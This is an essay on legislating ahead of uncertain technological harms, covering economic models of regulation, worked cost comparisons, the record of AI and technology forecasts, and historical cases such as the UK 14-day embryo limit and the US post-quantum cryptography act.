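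In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from automated disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, but governments are unlikely to have the information to set it. A simpler policy that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and makes the most dangerous ones wait until a fixed date can still improve on leaving firms alone. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial. It looks more like an anticipatory statute that sets the date from which adoption is allowed.

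### A fee and a hard limit

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that regulators and firms have the same information, but in practice a developer usually knows more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this situation with one developer and one regulator. The developer pushes its research to higher levels, which nobody can reverse, and learns privately whether the technology is harmful. At any given level of confidence about whether it is harmful, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does.

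The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that leaves the regulator best off when the developer's learning unfolds in the worst possible way. They prove that a simple rule achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more after that, and must stop at a hard limit.

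Below the limit, the rule does not distort the developer's decision to stop. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the regulator want to stop. The limit deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be.

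Suppose the developer and the public each gain 10 if a technology is safe, but the developer loses 10 and the public loses 200 if it is harmful. The developer continues whenever it is more than 50 percent sure the technology is safe, while the public would want it to be more than 95 percent sure. A developer that is 70 percent sure therefore continues, and each month without an accident makes it a little more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, this kind of learning can lead to unbounded losses, even when both sides dislike risk. A tax at a constant rate does not prevent this, but one that rises steeply enough does, only because it works like a limit.

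If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its own estimate of safety changes, not merely because the developer sounds more confident. A regulator without its own experts has to keep its original limit, which is a formal version of Winter and Bullock's argument for hiring experts early.

The result supports hard legal thresholds, which must be in place before the developer reaches them. But it is less robust than the title suggests. The right limit still depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the probability that the technology is safe, and an error in that estimate carries over into the rule. The limit also stops a well-founded project at the same point as a reckless one. Finally, the model has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals that could continue the work in another country.

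### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing £1 billion of harm. A full rule passed now costs £60 million and prevents the harm completely.

Waiting costs nothing in the nine futures out of ten in which the danger is not real. In the tenth, a share s of the harm occurs before a late rule takes effect, and the rule itself costs 30, since it applies for fewer years. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.1 × (1,000s + 30), or 100s + 3. This equals the cost of acting now, 60, when s is 0.57, so acting now is cheaper if more than 57 percent of the harm would occur before a late rule took effect. For electric scooters, s might be 0.1, and waiting would cost 13. For an engineered virus, s might be close to 1, and waiting would cost about 100.

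Under a conditional law, monitoring costs 5 whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the trigger brings the rule into force after only a tenth of the harm has occurred. The expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × (100 + 30), or 18, which is much less than 60 and less than the cost of waiting whenever s is above 0.15.

Triggers can fail, for instance because a developer has gamed the test. Let s be 0.8, so that waiting costs 83. If the trigger fails, the legislature bears that cost plus 5 for monitoring, for an expected cost of 88. If the probability of failure is m, the law's expected cost is 18(1 − m) + 88m, or 18 + 70m. Acting now is better once m exceeds 0.6.

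False alarms do less harm here. Even if the trigger went off in every future where the danger was not real, it would add only 0.9 × 30 = 27, bringing the total to 45. With these numbers, a legislature should prefer a sensitive trigger to one that rarely goes off by mistake.

### What the models leave out

The example uses a probability of 10 percent, but the probability is usually what legislators disagree about. The table shows the expected costs at other probabilities, with s still at 0.8.

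| Probability of harm | Wait | Full rule now | Conditional law, trigger always works | Conditional law, trigger fails one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 60 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 8.3 | 60 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 83 | 60 | 18 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 415 | 60 | 70 | 157.5 |

With a reliable trigger, the conditional law has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 0.7 and 42 percent, so a legislator who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent could vote for the same bill. Some disagreements are too wide for this range to cover. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which experts and forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100 on the extreme risks of AI. People may also dislike unknown odds more than known ones. *Precautionary Principle* lists this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, as a possible economic reason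 for precaution.

Lobbying raises the expected cost of waiting because it may stop the late rule from passing. If s is 0.3 and the late rule is certain to pass, waiting costs 33, much less than acting now. If the industry has a 50 percent chance of blocking the rule, and all of the harm occurs when it does, the expected cost of waiting rises to 66.5, which is more than the cost of acting now. Gould and Van Loo (2025) describe similar pressures in explaining why the US Congress passes too few laws to prevent financial crises. Members care most about the next election, prevention imposes costs now, and the firms that would pay mobilise against it. Uncertainty about future harm gives those firms an easy argument. Such pressures could also defeat an early law, so showing that acting early is worthwhile does not make it more likely to happen.

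Rules that are hard to repeal have the opposite effect. Suppose the full rule costs 60 over its planned life, but legislators can repeal it halfway through if the danger turns out not to be real. Its expected cost falls to 33, and acting now is better than waiting once s exceeds 0.3. If they leave a useless rule in place for twice as long as planned, the expected cost rises to 114. Waiting can never cost more than 103, so acting now would be a mistake at any value of s. The difficulty of repealing statutes, which Dickinson and Frazier complain about, could therefore determine whether legislators should act now or wait, and a credible sunset clause could be more useful than a better forecast.

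The example also assumes that the legislature controls the whole risk. If half of the harm would come from companies in other countries, the full rule still costs 60 and leaves 50 of harm, for a total of 110, which is again more than waiting can cost. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global, because each country pays for its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone. An agreement between governments could restore the case for the rule, and governments have reason to start early because negotiating one takes time.

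The 60 is the hardest figure to check, and it should include the value of the lost products that Dickinson warns about. If they were worth another 45, the full rule would cost 105 and be worse than waiting at any value of s. The conditional law would do better because it doesn't restrict inventors until it is triggered.

### When the possible losses are enormous

Expected-loss calculations become unreliable when the possible losses are very large. A panel might give a 10 percent chance to a loss of 1,000, a 1 percent chance to a loss of 10,000, a 0.1 percent chance to a loss of 100,000, and so on without end. Each item adds 100 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit and would justify any rule, however burdensome. If the panel stops the list at some point, the total depends on where it stops.

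A single unlikely loss can determine whether a rule is justified. A rule that costs 60 is easily justified if it prevents a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, because the expected loss is 1,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is 1 and the rule is a waste. No panel of experts can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

One reply is that the benefits may be just as large, because a technology that might cause a catastrophe might also prevent one or make everyone's descendants much richer. If a restriction has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking a gain of a billion, that cancels the expected loss from leaving the technology unrestricted, and legislators can't use the calculation to decide.

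Whether the two sides balance depends partly on how much people who already consume a lot value consuming more. Acemoglu and Lensman discuss a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In the model, the decision to use AI depends on people's aversion to risk and on whether their utility has an upper bound. Enough growth could in principle justify almost any risk of extinction unless there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. With such a limit, no amount of growth can make up for a large enough risk.

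The case for delay also depends on whether the benefits can be postponed. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discount the future faster than the technology improves, which keeps the total benefit finite. As the rate of improvement approaches the discount rate, the total benefit grows without limit, yet the best level of adoption falls to nearly zero, because a short delay loses little of that benefit while a disaster would do lasting damage. This argument is strong when the benefits will still be available in ten years, but weak when patients will die before a delayed cure arrives or when no later parliament lifts a temporary restriction.

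## How accurate forecasts of technology and its risks have been

The worked example assumed a 10 percent chance of harm. A real legislature has to take that figure from a forecast, and it may need forecasts of three things: whether a capability will arrive, whether it will cause harm, and whether a given rule would reduce that harm. The chemists' 30 percent estimate for the desktop machine covers only the chance that a ten-step model will arrive. It doesn't cover the chance that a buyer would use one to poison people, or that a lock would prevent this.

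In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate how large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

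| Type of forecast | What the specialists expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a capability | Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025 |
| Harm | The median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had that ability | Unknown, since the forecast is for 2028 |
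| Effect of a rule | If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the risk would be 1.25 percent, but safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut it to 0.4 percent | Unknown |

Only the capability forecast has an outcome so far, and it put the date about five years too late. Nearly all the other AI forecasts that anyone has scored also concern what the systems can do.

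### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The most thorough test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 questions with known outcomes.

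Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Four questions were about AI's results on a set of mathematics problems, a multiple-choice exam, a reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

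If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the errors look more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. A committee should probably ask first for the current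 trend, and then for a panel's median forecast rather than a single witness's opinion.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best system scored 40.7. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity test (62 percent, against an actual 82) and too high for a programming test (88 percent, against 80.9). Many of them followed AI closely and expected fast progress, so other people's forecasts might have been less accurate.

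The same group was less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. These errors matter more for legislation than the forecasts of test scores do, because laws deal with a technology's effects on people.

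### Dates that move faster than a bill

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most work are harder to assess because this has not happened. Experts' estimates also differ by decades.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

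The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects powerful AI much sooner, but it has moved its dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then its own development during 2027. By the end of 2025 progress seemed slower, and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

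The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

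The main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive of their models. They treat the miss as a sign that something was wrong with the model, but have not settled on what.

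Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same evidence more cautiously in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

Differences in definition cannot explain most of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, since beating top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, the harder target. Timing may explain some of it, because the panel answered months before METR's estimate. One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. The experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a skilled person would need, to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's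 Mythos model. This result does not refute a median date of 2050, but the 2022 forecasts also underestimated progress.

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, as Malouche's Bayesian updating requires, but statutes change much more slowly. Officials who started drafting a bill in January 2026 around a danger expected in 2030 could have seen the expected date move to 2027 before the bill became law. A duty that begins when a model passes a test is less affected by such changes than one that begins on a fixed date.

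### Machines as forecasters

AI systems may soon make it easier to update forecasts frequently. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

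In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and another came second, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than treating them as strict tests against people. It also suggests that using forecasts in decisions may now be harder than producing them.

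These contests mostly concern events a few months away. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days ahead. The chemists' forecast, however, covers ten years, and no tournament has yet shown that people or machines forecast well that far ahead. Machines that do well on current questions will still need years to build a long-range record.

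### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have underestimated other technologies too. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, repeatedly underestimated solar power in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Its main scenarios tended to show yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. The 2010 edition showed the world reaching about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity around 2024. The world passed that level by early 2015 and had roughly ten times as much by 2024. The agency has pointed out that its scenarios show the consequences of stated policies and are not predictions. That is a reasonable defence of one edition, but a government that used the figures for planning would still have underestimated solar growth.

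Experts sometimes overestimate technology too. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about two other climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 0.60 million, 60 times as much. Solar panels may have done better because they are small and mass-produced, but three technologies are too few to establish a rule.

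A legislature therefore cannot correct its forecasts by moving every date forward, but it can consider how each kind of error would affect a particular bill. Conditional laws work better when forecasts overestimate progress than when they underestimate it, because a surprisingly early breakthrough may arrive before the public laboratory is ready to test it. Preparatory work should start early for this reason, even when the danger seems distant.

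### From capability to harm

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted AI's usefulness in a real laboratory rather than its test scores. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

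Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare the predictions with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
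| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work but made the worst predictions, although the forecasting groups were too small to prove much about expertise. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on completing all three tasks, which about five people did in one group and four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's report, finds that novices with AI were probably more likely to get through the intermediate steps.

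Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. A legislature that treated the test score as a measure of danger would have misjudged the risk in 2025. It could also err by treating that trial as conclusive, because models have improved a great deal since. In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Epoch AI's median forecaster had given that change a 30 percent chance. But the rating is the company's judgement of what its models can do, not a measure of harm they have caused.

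The trial narrowed the disagreement among forecasters. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 were much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. An experiment of this kind may be better value for legislators than another survey of opinion.

It may never be possible to judge how accurate the outbreak estimates were. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, forecasts of 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent will both look sensible. Even if the true risk were 1.5 percent every year, there would be about a 22 percent chance of a century without an outbreak.

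The problem is worse for the largest harms. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. A parliament could not easily settle the matter by trusting whoever has the better record on short-term questions, because in the 2022 tournament accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk.

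### Whether the rule will work

Forecasts of a rule's effects have been tested the least. The specialists in the biosecurity study thought that safeguards and DNA screening would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. To check this, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the rule, perhaps by comparing countries that adopted it with countries that did not. Because the event is so rare, this could take generations. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that evidence on how well AI safeguards work in practice is still limited, and advises governments not to depend on any single forecast of progress.

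A forecast of a rule's effect also has to include enforcement. If only some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, a determined buyer will go to one that doesn't, and most of the benefit may disappear.

Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. In its second round, 18 experts rated six factors that might keep the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, useful as the technology changes. Enough resources for enforcement scored 80 out of a possible 90, and the power to update details through secondary legislation scored 71. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which is supposed to stop a law from going out of date, scored 65, and regulatory sandboxes scored lowest, at 61.

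What the panel wanted differed most from what it expected on international cooperation. Strong global institutions for AI governance by 2030 were considered desirable by 86 percent of the panel, but likely by only 28 percent. In addition, 81 percent expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. If these expectations are right, an assessment that assumes full enforcement and international cooperation will overstate what a statute can do.

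Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry participants may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The panel also never received the full first-round results, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a normal Delphi. Its probability ratings are hard to score because "likely" had no defined percentage. Few panellists expected governments to restrict the largest models severely on safety grounds, and that judgement has held up so far.

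The survey did not measure which laws lasted, so the preference for enforcement over drafting remains an opinion. Ojanen and colleagues find some support for it in Pablo Ibáñez Colomo's study of EU telecommunications law, which attributes how long a law lasts mainly to legislators' continuing commitment to it.

### How many warnings are true

Even a good warning system produces many false alarms when dangerous technologies are rare. Suppose advisers assess 20 new technologies, two of which are dangerous. They correctly flag 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 20 percent of the rest. On average, they issue 1.6 correct warnings (80 percent of 2) and 3.6 false ones (20 percent of 18), so only about 31 percent of their warnings are correct.

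Suppose a reporting duty costs £1 million per technology and a ban costs £100 million, including the value of the products people lose. Reporting duties on every flagged technology would cost £5.2 million, with £3.6 million of that wasted on harmless ones. Bans would cost £520 million, with £360 million wasted.

The bans would break even if each dangerous technology would otherwise do £325 million of harm. Reporting duties that prevented only a tenth of the harm would break even at £32.5 million. A 31 percent warning therefore justifies a light duty in many cases, but it justifies a ban only against very large harms, which might well include a mass poisoning.

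The legislature could also use the reports to check the first warning. If a second assessment is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will on average confirm 1.28 of the 1.6 true warnings and 0.72 of the 3.6 false ones. About 64 percent of the technologies flagged twice would be dangerous, and a ban limited to them would affect far fewer harmless technologies. But 0.72 of the two dangerous technologies would escape the ban, compared with 0.4 if the legislature had acted on the first warning. That may be too many if the harm is irreversible.

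All these figures assume that one technology in ten is dangerous. If the share were one in 100, only about 4 percent of first warnings would be true. Nobody knows the real share, although counts of past false alarms give some indication. The benefit of a second opinion depends just as heavily on whether the two panels are independent. Panels that read the same papers and share assumptions could easily make the same mistake, as the forecasters did on all four AI questions in 2022.

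## Past laws passed before the harm, and counts of false alarms

Legislatures have acted on uncertain warnings about technology before. Five such laws, on embryos, lasers, tape recorders, brain data and encryption, are worth comparing on what the drafters foresaw, whom each law bound, what happened next, and what burdens it imposed or harms it prevented.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Louise Brown, the first person conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in 1978. Six years later a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists keep no human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the future axis of the body. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee treated the streak's appearance as the start of an individual's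 development. Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which applies to everyone who works with human embryos in the UK and sets a maximum penalty of ten years in prison.

For a quarter of a century the limit restrained nobody, because embryos in the laboratory died well before day 14. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then ended their experiments to respect the limit. Since then it has kept researchers from observing a stage at which many miscarriages and birth defects are thought to originate. In 2024 the regulator that the Act set up recommended extending the limit to 28 days.

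The harm that concerned Warnock's committee was moral, so no later evidence can show whether the law prevented it, but the law's political effect is clearer. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether, though the bill ran out of time. In 1990, when the proposal included a strict limit and a licensing authority, MPs voted 364 to 193 to let research continue. Other things had changed in those five years, and scientists had campaigned for much of that time, but the limit probably made MPs more willing to permit research.

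The Act's definitions did not last as well as its limit. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but the method used to clone Dolly the sheep in 1996 doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos.

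### Blinding lasers

By the late 1980s several armies were working on portable lasers that could destroy a soldier's sight from far away. The eye focuses the beam onto the retina, which doctors cannot repair if it is badly burnt. Sweden and Switzerland pressed for a ban, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently.

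This forecast was unusually well supported. The weapons already existed as prototypes, a Chinese company was advertising one for export, and known physics was enough to predict the injury. The drafters only had to predict that armies would buy and use the weapons.

The protocol has more than a hundred member states and provides for no inspections. It also lets armies use lasers to aim, measure distance and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this blinds someone as a side effect. No army is known to have used lasers to blind soldiers in large numbers since. The ban may be the reason, or commanders may have seen little use for a weapon that does less harm than a rifle. The best evidence that the ban had an effect is that the United States, which had resisted it, changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled its main programme the next month. Armies gave up little because they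 kept the lasers they most wanted, which also helps explain why they accepted the ban.

### Digital tape recorders

Copies of an analogue cassette get worse with each generation, but digital audio tape, which Sony launched in 1987, could be copied repeatedly without losing quality. Record companies foresaw that one purchased album could supply a whole school. After years of threats, negotiation and a lawsuit by songwriters, the music and electronics industries agreed on a text that Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

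The Act required makers and importers of digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers also paid royalties of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media, and the money went to musicians, songwriters and their companies. In exchange, consumers gained protection from lawsuits over private copying on these devices.

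Few households ever bought a digital tape recorder. The copying the record industry feared came through personal computers, which the drafters had left out of the Act at the computer industry's insistence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a "digital audio recording device" under the Act because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. Napster, which let people swap music files online, appeared the same month. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half over the next fifteen years, though economists disagree about how much of the fall copying caused.

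The prediction of harm behind this Act was good, but the law failed because it regulated only one kind of machine, and the industry that made the more important kind had negotiated an exemption. Winter and Bullock use the Act as evidence that governments predict technology badly. But better foresight about computers might not have helped, since their makers would have had an even stronger reason to lobby.

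### Brain data in Chile

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment, which came out of the Senate's futures committee, requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It instructs the legislature to regulate how both are used on people and to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Its supporters foresaw devices that could read or alter thoughts, though no product on sale at the time could do either.

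The amendment mainly bound the legislature, and the detailed bill meant to follow it had not become law when the first case arose. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had led the campaign for the amendment, bought Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records faint electrical signals through the scalp. He complained that Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers and would not let him export them without a paid licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it complied with privacy law.

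In August 2023 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the headset complied with Chilean rules. The case shows that courts can apply a broadly worded principle to a product before detailed legislation exists. It is much weaker evidence that the amendment prevented harm. Girardi had helped create the right he claimed, nobody showed that Emotiv had misused the recordings, and the court also relied on human rights treaties and an older law on medical research. Girardi had also invoked ordinary data-protection law, so he might have won the deletion without the amendment. The ruling's drawbacks are equally hard to estimate, because a company deciding whether to sell a new device in Chile still had to guess what the principle required.

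### Encryption, quantum computers and AI

Most encryption on the internet relies on calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. A large enough quantum computer could do some of these calculations quickly. Nobody had built one by December 2022, when Congress passed the *Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act* (2022). In the Act's findings, Congress warned that adversaries could steal encrypted data now and wait for a quantum computer that could decrypt it.

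A rule of thumb from the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca explains the hurry. Some secrets will leak if the years they must last plus the years it takes to replace the encryption exceed the years until somebody can break the old method. For example, if secrets must last 10 years, replacement takes 8, and a machine that can break the old encryption is 15 years away, everything sent in the last three years of the replacement programme will still be sensitive when the machine arrives.

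The Act binds only federal agencies. The White House budget office had 180 days to tell each agency to list the systems that a quantum computer could break, and to keep the list up to date. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, methods believed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, the budget office had a year to require agencies to plan their migration to these methods. NIST issued the first standards in August 2024. The Act sets no date for finishing the work and exempts national security systems. A White House report required by the Act estimated that migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

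The first serious test came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat, although the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend such research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate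 research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Congress had therefore foreseen the harm but expected it from a different cause, and preparing for quantum computers still helped. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies could respond by moving a planned migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Without the earlier preparation for quantum computers, they would have had to find and test replacements first.

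If someone can break an old encryption method four years into an eight-year migration, the new encryption still does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied, and traffic on unconverted systems remains exposed for another four years.

The Act also deserves only part of the credit. NIST began its search for new standards in 2016. A month before the Act became law, the White House had asked agencies for inventories by 4 May 2023, according to SC Magazine's *Quantum computing cybersecurity bill receives Biden OK*. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that an executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline for completing the migration from 2035 to 2030. For the exempt national security systems, new commercial equipment must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and agencies must phase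 out by 2030 any older equipment that cannot, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. But the Act's main contribution may be its durability, because a statute is harder to undo than a presidential order, as the fate of the proposed AI reporting rule showed.

Luck also played a part, because AI could have weakened the replacements instead. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The evidence was easy to check because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can test the code.

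On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the attack falls far short of breaking either one. The Free Press Journal reports that Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards. But the company now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics. If the result had been much stronger, agencies that followed the Act would have been migrating to vulnerable standards.

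Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, would help in either case. Congress mentioned it in the Act, but only as a "sense of Congress", which states an opinion and binds nobody. With hindsight, it should have been one of the duties, because agencies that can replace their algorithms easily don't need to know which ones will fail. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green is fairly optimistic about the timing. He writes that a general replacement is about the best time for a powerful new way to find flaws to arrive, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

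### How little a quiet record proves

Commentators remember these five laws because something notable happened to them. A fair sample would also include forgotten laws against dangers that never came, and bills whose failure harmed no one. Single cases can still show how a law works or fails. The tape-recorder law, for example, shows that a definition can exempt the machine the law most needs to cover, though these five cases cannot show how often that happens.

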